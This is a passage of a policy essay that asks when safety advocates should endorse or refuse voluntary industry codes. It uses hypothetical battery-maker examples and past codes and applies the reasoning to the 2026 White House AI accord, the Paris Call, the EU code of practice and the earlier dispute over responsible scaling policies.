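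Even a bill that passed both houses would have gone to a president who opposed it, and overriding a veto would have required two thirds of each house. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump continued to oppose. On the day of the accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Johnson also explained the lack of legislation by saying that consensus had proved "elusive".

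The accord therefore looks more like a result of resistance to regulation than a cause of it. Officials who already disliked the idea of a law chose a voluntary code, then cited it when asked about a law. But the accord may still have strengthened that resistance, because Johnson would have found it harder to say that Congress should keep deliberating without an accord to point to.

The earlier method of weighing a code against the chance of a law also works for the accord. Suppose a law would provide one unit of protection a year, starting after one year, and the accord provides a tenth as much from the start. Over three years, people without the accord get two units if the law passes and none if it doesn't. With the accord, they get 2.1 units if the law passes and 0.3 if it doesn't, whether because the accord blocked it or because no law was coming.

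| Chance of a law without the accord | How likely the accord must be to block it before it does net harm |
|---|---|
| 10% | It can't do net harm |
| 20% | More than 72% |
| 50% | More than 22% |
| 80% | More than 10% |

With a hostile president and stalled talks, the chance of a strong federal law within a year was probably low, towards the top of this table, where a weak code is unlikely to do net harm. But Schatz said that if AI caused a "catastrophic event" before the election, the Senate should return to Washington to deal with it. After such an event, a law might become probable within days. The accord would then be far more dangerous than it was in September if legislators used it as a reason to wait.

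### The commitments of 2023

By contrast, a binding requirement followed the previous set of White House commitments within months. Seven companies made the first pledges in July 2023. Eight more, including Adobe, IBM and Nvidia, made often similar promises in September, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*. On 30 October, President Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to require developers of the most powerful AI models to give the government the results of their safety tests.

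A binding rule arrived just over three months after the first voluntary code. It was narrow because it made companies share information but set no standard for the models themselves. The voluntary pledges may have helped by showing that companies could test their models for severe risks and report the results. But officials were already working on the rule when they announced the pledges, so it would probably have come anyway.

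Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office, and the voluntary commitments had no legal force to fill the gap. An act of Congress would have been much harder to undo. The pledges and the order may together have made an act seem less urgent during the 18 months when a president who favoured regulation could have signed one. There is little direct evidence for this, and Congress rarely passes major technology laws quickly even when it has no substitute.

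The difference between 2023 and 2026 supports the view that binding rules depend more on a government's intentions than on whether a voluntary code exists. In both years, leading AI companies went to the White House and promised safety measures that nobody could enforce. Biden's officials presented the 2023 promises as a bridge to regulation and issued a rule, while Trump's officials presented the 2026 promises as an alternative to regulation and issued none. Two cases that differ in many other ways can't settle the question, but they count against the idea that voluntary pledges stop binding rules by themselves.

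### After the signing

The administration did start to follow up on the accord. Five days after the signing, Trump announced a task force led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Semafor reported that the task force and the companies agreed on 3 December to deadlines for four of the accord's main goals (quoted in Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*).

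By 31 December, each company is to have an internal team monitoring the safety of its models and an outside auditor. Control standards and board reviews have January deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). There is still no penalty for missing a deadline (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

These dates make the accord somewhat stronger, because anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor, and officials now have a reason to ask. But the value of the audits will depend on what standards the auditors apply and whether anyone outside the company sees the findings. The start-up AIUC has already published a standard for AI safety audits, written with input from several prominent AI companies. If the industry writes the standard, chooses the auditor and receives the report, the audits could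 be as unreliable as the ones that rated the peanut plant "superior".

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The French AI safety group CeSIA criticised the text as too weak, according to The Next Web.

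CeSIA criticizes the Paris Call for being weak, but that doesn't show that the Call delayed binding rules. It could hardly have displaced the European Union's AI Act, which was already in place and applies in France whatever companies promise. A delay is more plausible in a country without such a law, where ministers could point to the Call as evidence that they had acted.

Despite voluntary AI pledges, twenty-one countries and the European Commission have called for mandatory testing. Their call is not legally binding either, but it keeps a stricter demand on the agenda, which is one of the conditions under which weak codes have tended to become stronger.

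The debate over legislation continued in Washington after the signing. On the day of the accord, Republican senator Josh Hawley argued in the Washington Post, on national security grounds, for compulsory testing before release. Cruz had said his committee could take up a bill only in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress in January. After the midterms, House members discussed federal standards that would leave stronger state laws in force. According to the magazine Reason, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, said a ban on AI systems that build better AI should be a priority for the next Congress.

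None of these ideas had become law by early December. They survived, which shows that the accord did not end demand for legislation, but it may have made some of them seem less urgent to the people who decide what gets a vote.

### Telling a cause from a symptom

The most direct evidence of a delay would be a legislator who supported a binding rule before the accord and then cited the accord as a reason to wait. When the European Commission put off regulating rating agencies in 2006, for example, it cited the industry's code as one reason. Johnson came close to providing such evidence in September, but nobody has shown that he was ready to back a law before the companies signed. None of the other legislators Roll Call quoted that day cited the accord as a reason for changing position.

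Records of the negotiations would also help show whether the accord delayed binding rules. The evidence for a delay would be much stronger if the White House began drafting the accord because a bill was gaining votes, or if companies used the accord to lobby wavering senators. It would be weaker if officials drafted the accord after the Senate talks had collapsed, mainly to answer public alarm about the hacking incidents. Researchers got some evidence about the motives behind Responsible Care from confidential industry papers, but only years later.

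The January deadlines could provide an earlier test. If Cruz and Klobuchar reach agreement and House leaders then say they want to see the first audits before scheduling a vote, that would be a delay with a known start and cause. If companies miss the deadlines and Congress still does nothing, that would suggest the accord was never the main obstacle. If a missed deadline brings a quick vote, at least some legislators had probably been waiting to see whether the voluntary approach worked, as the Europeans did with their carmakers.

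The content of any eventual law matters as much as its date. Congress could pass a bill in 2027 that requires only the accord's four layers, and supporters could fairly say that the voluntary code had led to a binding one. But that law would lack the public board, the 45 days of government access before release and the duty to report incidents that are in Warner's bill. To show that the accord had limited the law in this way, one would still have to rule out Cruz's older objection to giving a board that much power as the cause.

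## When should advocates refuse to endorse a code?

The battery makers will publish their code whether or not the fire-safety charity endorses it, so the charity has to weigh only what its logo would add. The logo would attract more firms, and the charity could offer it in exchange for a better text. But the logo may also help the code prevent a law from being passed.

Suppose that the code prevents 10 injuries a year and that parliament will pass a law in four years that would prevent 60. If advocates lend the code their logo, a few more firms join and the code prevents 12 injuries a year, or 8 more over the four years. But each month that the law is delayed beyond then results in 4 more injuries, because the code prevents 48 fewer a year than the law would. The logo therefore does net harm if it delays the law by more than two months.

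The answer changes if the law has only a one in ten chance of ever passing. Over ten years, the logo would then have to delay the law by almost four years to do net harm.

The charity can only guess at the delay, but it can learn more about the benefit by asking the trade association which firms would join because of the logo. If none would, and the text is already final, adding the logo would protect nobody, and even a small political risk is enough reason to withhold it.

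### Partners and critics

Thomas Lyon's *The Environmental Movement Good Cops and Bad Cops*, published in Resources, describes two ways campaign groups deal with companies. Some act as partners, offering expertise and public praise. The Environmental Defense Fund, for example, worked with McDonald's to get rid of foam burger boxes. Others act as critics and threaten a company's reputation. After a two-year campaign by the Rainforest Action Network, Home Depot announced in 1999 that it would stop selling wood from endangered forests by 2002.

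Advocates who criticize a company can help those who work with it, because the company will concede more to a friendly group if the alternative is a hostile campaign. Ensia's *Environmental activism needs good cops and bad cops* (2015) compares this to a police interrogation, in which the suspect turns to the gentler officer. The political economist David Baron has modelled the same relationship between radical and moderate activists, which social scientists call the radical flank effect.

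If the charity's logo would bring the battery makers 10 in extra sales, they would accept changes to their code that cost them up to 10. Now a second group threatens a boycott that would cost the firms 40, and the logo would halve that loss. The logo would then be worth another 20 to them, or 30 in total, so the charity could ask for changes that cost up to 30.

But the logo is worth more only because it protects the firms from their critics. If the second group is also campaigning for a law, the logo may protect the firms from the law too. The charity has the most bargaining power when a law is a serious possibility, which is also when its endorsement can do the most harm.

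Lyon thinks the value of such deals depends on the alternative. If effective regulation is possible, a deal with a few companies may divert political will from rules that would bind every company. If special interests have blocked regulation, the deal may be the only way to change anything. A partnership can also ask for a law instead of a code. The US Climate Action Partnership, a coalition of companies and environmental groups, recommended mandatory limits on emissions. A climate bill based on its proposals passed the House of Representatives in June 2009 but died in the Senate.

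Endorsements also carry risks for the endorser. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, drew widespread criticism when it backed a line of Clorox cleaning products and received 5% of the revenue. *Resources* adds that an endorsement can increase total pollution if it raises sales of a cleaner but still polluting product.

### Refusals and exits

A refusal by American unions seems to have changed a code more than any other refusal has. In 1996 the Clinton administration brought clothing companies, unions and human rights groups together as the Apparel Industry Partnership to write a code against sweatshops. In November 1998 some members agreed to set up a monitoring body, the Fair Labor Association. Two unions and a coalition of religious investors refused to join, objecting that the code did not require a living wage and that companies could choose their own monitors.

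Student campaigners took up these objections and pressed universities, which license their names to clothing companies, to demand something stronger. In 2000 the campaigners and their allies launched a rival monitor, the Worker Rights Consortium, with no companies on its board. Two years later the Fair Labor Association began choosing the monitors itself and publishing what they found. Competition from the consortium probably contributed to these changes, but the human rights groups that had stayed in the association may also have helped from inside. The association still did not require a living wage.

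British health groups had less success with the Responsibility Deal. Six organisations, including the British Medical Association and the Royal College of Physicians, refused to sign its alcohol pledges in March 2011. They complained that the pledges were neither specific nor measurable, and that ministers had no plan if the pledges failed. The Deal went ahead anyway. In 2012 the government announced a minimum price for alcohol, which the health groups wanted, but it shelved the plan in July 2013. Cancer Research UK and two other organisations then left the Deal. Scotland passed a minimum price law in 2012 and brought it into force in 2018, after the whisky industry lost a long court case. England still had no such law by 2025.

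The U.S. Commerce Department began hosting talks in 2014 on a voluntary code for commercial facial recognition. Nine privacy and consumer advocates walked out in June 2015 after no company or trade association in the talks would agree even that a company needs a person's consent before using the technology to identify them by name on a public street. A year later, the remaining participants published recommendations that did not require consent.

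The walkout left the industry unable to present its text as a consensus, but it did not lead to a federal law. Most of the pressure on companies came from an Illinois law that had required consent for face scans since 2008. Facebook later paid $650 million to settle a case under that law. If privacy groups had supported the weaker federal text, the industry could have used their support to argue for overriding the Illinois law.

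Two other exits changed little. One was Global Witness's departure in December 2011 from the Kimberley Process, a scheme it had helped create to keep diamonds that fund rebel armies off the market. Governments apply the scheme through their own laws, so it is more binding than most voluntary codes. Global Witness left after the scheme let Zimbabwe export diamonds from fields where the country's army had killed about 200 miners. The scheme's definition of a conflict diamond did not cover killings by a government's own forces. The scheme carried on, and in 2025 its members again failed to agree on a wider definition.

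In October 2020 the digital rights group Access Now left the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies had founded in 2016 to develop good practice. Access Now had seen no sign that the partnership was changing its corporate members' attitudes or getting them to consult campaigners regularly. The partnership continued with its corporate members still in it.

The American unions had an advantage over the other groups because universities were large buyers that could insist on a stricter monitor. No group's exit stopped a code by itself. But nobody can observe what would have happened if the groups had stayed, and refusals that persuade firms to improve a draft in private are seldom reported.

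### The dispute over responsible scaling policies

In 2023, AI safety advocates argued publicly about whether to endorse frontier safety frameworks, which were new and usually called "responsible scaling policies" ("scaling" means building larger and more capable models). The organisation that later became METR had proposed them that September. *ARC Evals responsible scaling practices* called them "one of the most promising paths forward" for reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe.

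Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had helped develop responsible scaling policies, defended them in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. He thought a very good policy might cut the risk tenfold, and that even Anthropic's preliminary one made a pause more likely if safeguards weren't ready. He did not think the policies could replace regulation, because some companies would never adopt them and nobody would oversee them properly. But he expected them to make regulation easier by showing officials what companies already did and getting people used to the idea that serious precautions might be necessary. He wrote that he would have had "significant reservations" if he had expected them to make regulation harder.

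Holden Karnofsky, who disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president, took a similar view. He acknowledged that governments might treat the policies as sufficient, or copy them into law without going further, but he thought this risk was fairly low. He argued that legislators would treat the companies' policies as a minimum if political support for regulation was strong, and that conditional promises to pause would still be a major improvement if it wasn't. *RSPs are pauses done right*, by an Anthropic researcher, also defended good policies of this kind as basically necessary as a first step.

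Siméon Campos, who worked on AI standards, replied in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*. He had four main objections:

- The policies did not say how much risk was acceptable. Anthropic described one danger as "unlikely", which could mean a chance of one in ten or one in a thousand.
- They tested for a few known dangers but had no systematic way of looking for others.
- An exception let a company carry on if it thought that less careful rivals were a greater danger. Campos called this the "white knight clause" and said that it killed the commitment, because every company thinks it is one of the good ones.
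- The name was reassuring. It implied that scaling would continue, and could make policymakers think that companies had the risks under control.

Campos also doubted that a weak first version would improve in time, and asked for an example from any industry of this happening within five years. A commenter replied that nobody was claiming the existing policies were sufficient, and that the disagreement was about whether adopting them would make better regulation easier to pass later. The commenter also expected many more opportunities to legislate before AI became extremely dangerous.

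By May 2024, when 16 companies promised in Seoul to publish safety policies, some advocates thought the campaign for them had achieved most of what it could. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36* described the policies as useful but not worth most of the movement's political energy, and called for binding rules.

Later events proved both sides partly right. Christiano and Karnofsky expected the policies to help with regulation, and within about two years California had required large developers to publish and follow their frameworks. The policies also did not stop legislators from trying for more. In August 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of how people used them. The EU's disinformation code is an example of the kind Campos requested, since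 its text became much stronger in four years, but companies then dropped many of their promises.

Campos was closer to the truth about the promise to pause, because Anthropic dropped it in the revision that Karnofsky led. Companies also still mostly decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, which was Campos's first objection.

Despite their dispute in 2023, Campos and Christiano both wanted binding rules, and both thought the word "responsible" could give a false sense of security. Even then, an advocate could have supported the first policies as experiments while denying that they were safe enough to serve as the model for a law. That position would have been compatible with most of what each of them wrote.

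### A test for refusing

Six conditions favour refusal, but only one of them is sufficient in every case.

| Condition | Is it enough alone? |
|---|---|
| The text would displace a stronger law | Yes |
| A binding rule is a live prospect | No, but it is enough if backers also offer the code as a substitute |
| Backers offer the code as a substitute for a rule | No, because there may be no rule to replace |
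| Nobody independent checks compliance | Only if the public will read the endorsement as a sign of safety |
| Nearly every firm joins, but the code demands little | No |
| The code has no review date or route to law | No |

Displacing a stronger law is enough reason to refuse, because the loss follows directly from the legal text and advocates don't have to guess how legislators will react. This could happen if a safe harbour let the battery makers set their own standard of care, or if a federal bill made a weak code the national standard and overrode stricter state laws. More members or better audits wouldn't fix this unless they made the code at least as protective as the law it displaced.

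If a rule is a real possibility and the code's backers offer the code in its place, an endorsement gives them evidence that safety advocates are satisfied. The European Commission used the rating agencies' code this way in 2006. The case for refusing depends on both conditions. Climate Challenge's backers could hardly have used it to stop an energy tax, because the tax had already failed. Britain's scam refund code came when regulators wanted to make refunds compulsory but didn't yet have the power to, so supporting the code did little to delay compulsory refunds.

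The more an endorsement adds to a code, the more likely a law must be before advocates should refuse. In the battery example, if the logo would delay the law by a year, it does net harm once the chance of a law is above one in three. If the logo would attract no new members, any chance of a law is reason enough to refuse. Signs that a law is likely include a bill with sponsors in both parties, a regulator that has begun consulting on a rule, and a recent disaster.

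A lack of independent checks matters most when an endorsement goes on a product or in an advertisement, because a cyclist who sees the charity's logo will assume that somebody has tested the battery, while a policy expert who reads the charity's comments on a draft won't. The charity can reasonably praise the text of an unenforced code, but it shouldn't vouch for the products of firms that nobody inspects.

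A code with broad coverage and low demands deserves suspicion, but the survey experiments differ on how much such codes weaken support for a law, so this condition should matter only when the decision is otherwise close. A missing review date also matters mainly when a law is possible, because the code could then delay it indefinitely. A distant review date, like the European carmakers', is nearly as bad.

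### Options between endorsing and refusing

Advocates can advise on a code without endorsing it. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part in drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and taking part did not commit them to the result. The main danger is that a company will later list its advisers as supporters. Advocates can reduce this risk by getting the company to agree in writing beforehand not to use their names, and by publishing their advice.

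Sometimes an advocate needs to ask for the text first. ARI's coalition letter about the government's confidential review framework praised the administration's AI efforts in general terms but avoided endorsing the framework, which the public couldn't read. The letter urged the administration to publish the framework and develop it openly.

Advocates can also endorse a code on stated conditions. Campos suggested that every responsible scaling policy should open with a disclaimer that it was voluntary, that the company couldn't show it was sufficient, and that governments shouldn't adopt it as public policy. The disclaimer would then point to a second document containing rules the company thought *would* be sufficient. An advocate could require similar wording in return for its support. The nudge experiments described earlier give some reason to think this would help.

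A company may quote an advocate's praise and leave out the conditions. In June 2026 the Future of Life Institute put both at the top of *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026), calling the order "an important step in the right direction" but adding that "voluntary frameworks are not enough". The Chinese broadcaster CGTN (2026) quoted both, along with the institute's demand that government have the power to block dangerous releases. Putting the praise and the demand next to each other makes selective quotation harder but can't prevent it.

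A public scorecard, such as SaferAI's for frontier frameworks, avoids the problem because it needs nobody's permission and grades each firm separately. Christiano welcomed this kind of specific criticism, to push developers and to show policymakers where the law should require more. But scorecards have to rely mostly on what firms publish, so a firm can score well for a well-written policy it doesn't follow.

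The last option is to endorse a code until a fixed date. The fire-safety charity could lend its logo for 18 months and withdraw it automatically unless an independent laboratory has begun testing the packs. Without such a date, leaving requires a new decision and a public quarrel, which an organisation may put off for years. Global Witness stayed in the Kimberley Process for almost nine years before leaving.

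An endorsement should also name the version of the code it covers, because companies can change their promises later. Wildeford gives the example of Google, which said in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance and removed that commitment in 2025. A group that had endorsed Anthropic's policy in 2023 because of its promise to pause would have had good reason to withdraw its endorsement in February 2026.

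### The test applied to three AI codes

| Condition | White House accord | Paris Call | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live prospect of a binding rule | Low in September 2026, but it could rise fast | Varies by country | The AI Act is already in force |
| Offered as a substitute | Yes, by some officials | No | No |
| Broad coverage, low demands | Yes | Low demands, but Google and Meta are missing | Broad coverage, firmer demands |
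| No independent checks | Auditors, but companies choose them | Outside evaluators "where appropriate" | Outside evaluation in most cases, and regulators |
| No review date or route to law | First deadlines set in December | No dates, but calls for clear regulation | Part of a legal regime |
| Displaces stronger law | Not by itself | No | No |
| Best response | Refuse | Endorse only on conditions | Endorse on conditions |

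Advocates have good reason not to endorse the White House accord. Basu described it as making self-regulation Washington's formal response to a run of alarming safety failures, and Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". An endorsement would have added almost nothing, because the text was final and the companies didn't need a charity's approval to carry it out. It might not have delayed a federal law much, since one was unlikely when the companies signed, but it could have become harmful if the chance of a law had risen.

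Advocates who refuse to endorse the accord can still ask for the names of the auditors, grade the companies on their December and January deadlines, and campaign for a law. They should oppose outright any bill in Congress that would make the accord's four layers a national standard overriding Illinois's requirement for outside evaluations, because the Illinois law is stronger.

Some advocates have looked beyond company commitments. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) covered the accord alongside the launch of Team Human, a movement for an international agreement to slow AI down. If Team Human grows, its criticism could lead companies to concede more to moderate groups.

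Whether advocates should refuse to endorse the Paris Call is less clear. Press reports counted six countries and ten companies among its signatories, but Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine of each, including Britain and Japan. The signatories agreed that a clear regulatory framework is needed and did not present the call as an alternative to law. They promised compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. Developers also promised to build ways of shutting down their models, including during training and internal use.

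Developers who signed the Paris Call agreed to support outside evaluation only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which may require nothing new. Safety groups disagreed about the Call. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists LawZero, AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's organisation, among its supporters, but CeSIA thought it too weak.

CeSIA's criticism and LawZero's support needn't conflict. The criticism could help LawZero ask for more, provided that LawZero is willing to withdraw its support if nothing happens. LawZero could reasonably make its support conditional on the signatories publishing, by a set date, their common framework for evaluating models and their first results, both of which they promised without a deadline.

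The EU code of practice is the easiest to support, because a company that doesn't sign, such as Meta, still has to obey the AI Act. The Act also lets the European Commission write common rules if officials find a code inadequate. An endorsement could persuade a hesitant company to sign, with little risk of preventing legislation, since the law already exists.

The code could also become a ceiling on regulation. If advocates praise it without reservation, regulators may find it harder to reject a company's own definition of acceptable risk. Advocates should therefore support the code only if regulators examine those definitions, and should say in advance what they would consider too lenient.

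### Does refusing give up influence?

Many advocates accept weak codes because they fear losing their place in the discussion, and that loss matters. After the privacy groups left the facial recognition talks, nobody with their views remained to argue over the wording. If staying would win a safeguard that protects many people, and no law is likely, an advocate should probably stay.

A group can often influence a code without endorsing it. It has the most leverage before it signs, while the companies still want its approval. After that it can only threaten to leave, and the Kimberley Process and the Partnership on AI both carried on without much trouble after groups left. Groups can also divide the work, with some criticising from outside while others negotiate, as unions and human rights organisations did over sweatshops.

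It also helps for advocates to act together, because a trade association that fails to get one charity's logo can ask another, perhaps one with lower standards. The six British health organisations refused together and the nine American privacy advocates left together, which made it harder for industry to dismiss them as lone objectors.

A related objection is that companies will stop making commitments if advocates always respond by demanding more. A reader of the Center for AI Safety's 2024 newsletter, who had experience with voluntary commitments in other industries, found it "frustrating and discouraging when the goalposts are always moving". The reader preferred to call the policies great but unfinished, so that companies had a reason to take the next step. Resources gives this worry some support, since firms that signal a willingness to change make attractive targets for further campaigns.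 Firms might therefore reasonably decide to concede nothing.

Advocates can deal with much of this by publishing their conditions before a company acts. The battery makers would then know they could earn the logo with independent laboratory tests and a pass mark, but not with a promise to take "appropriate steps". The charity could still publicly thank a firm for a specific improvement, such as withdrawing a dangerous pack, without endorsing the whole code.

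Advocates who stay inside a voluntary scheme should also check whether they have influence there. Once a year they could try to name a provision that exists because of them, or a decision that a company changed on their advice. Access Now left the Partnership on AI after concluding it could not point to such a change. A group in that position gives up little by leaving, and the companies lose the right to use its name.
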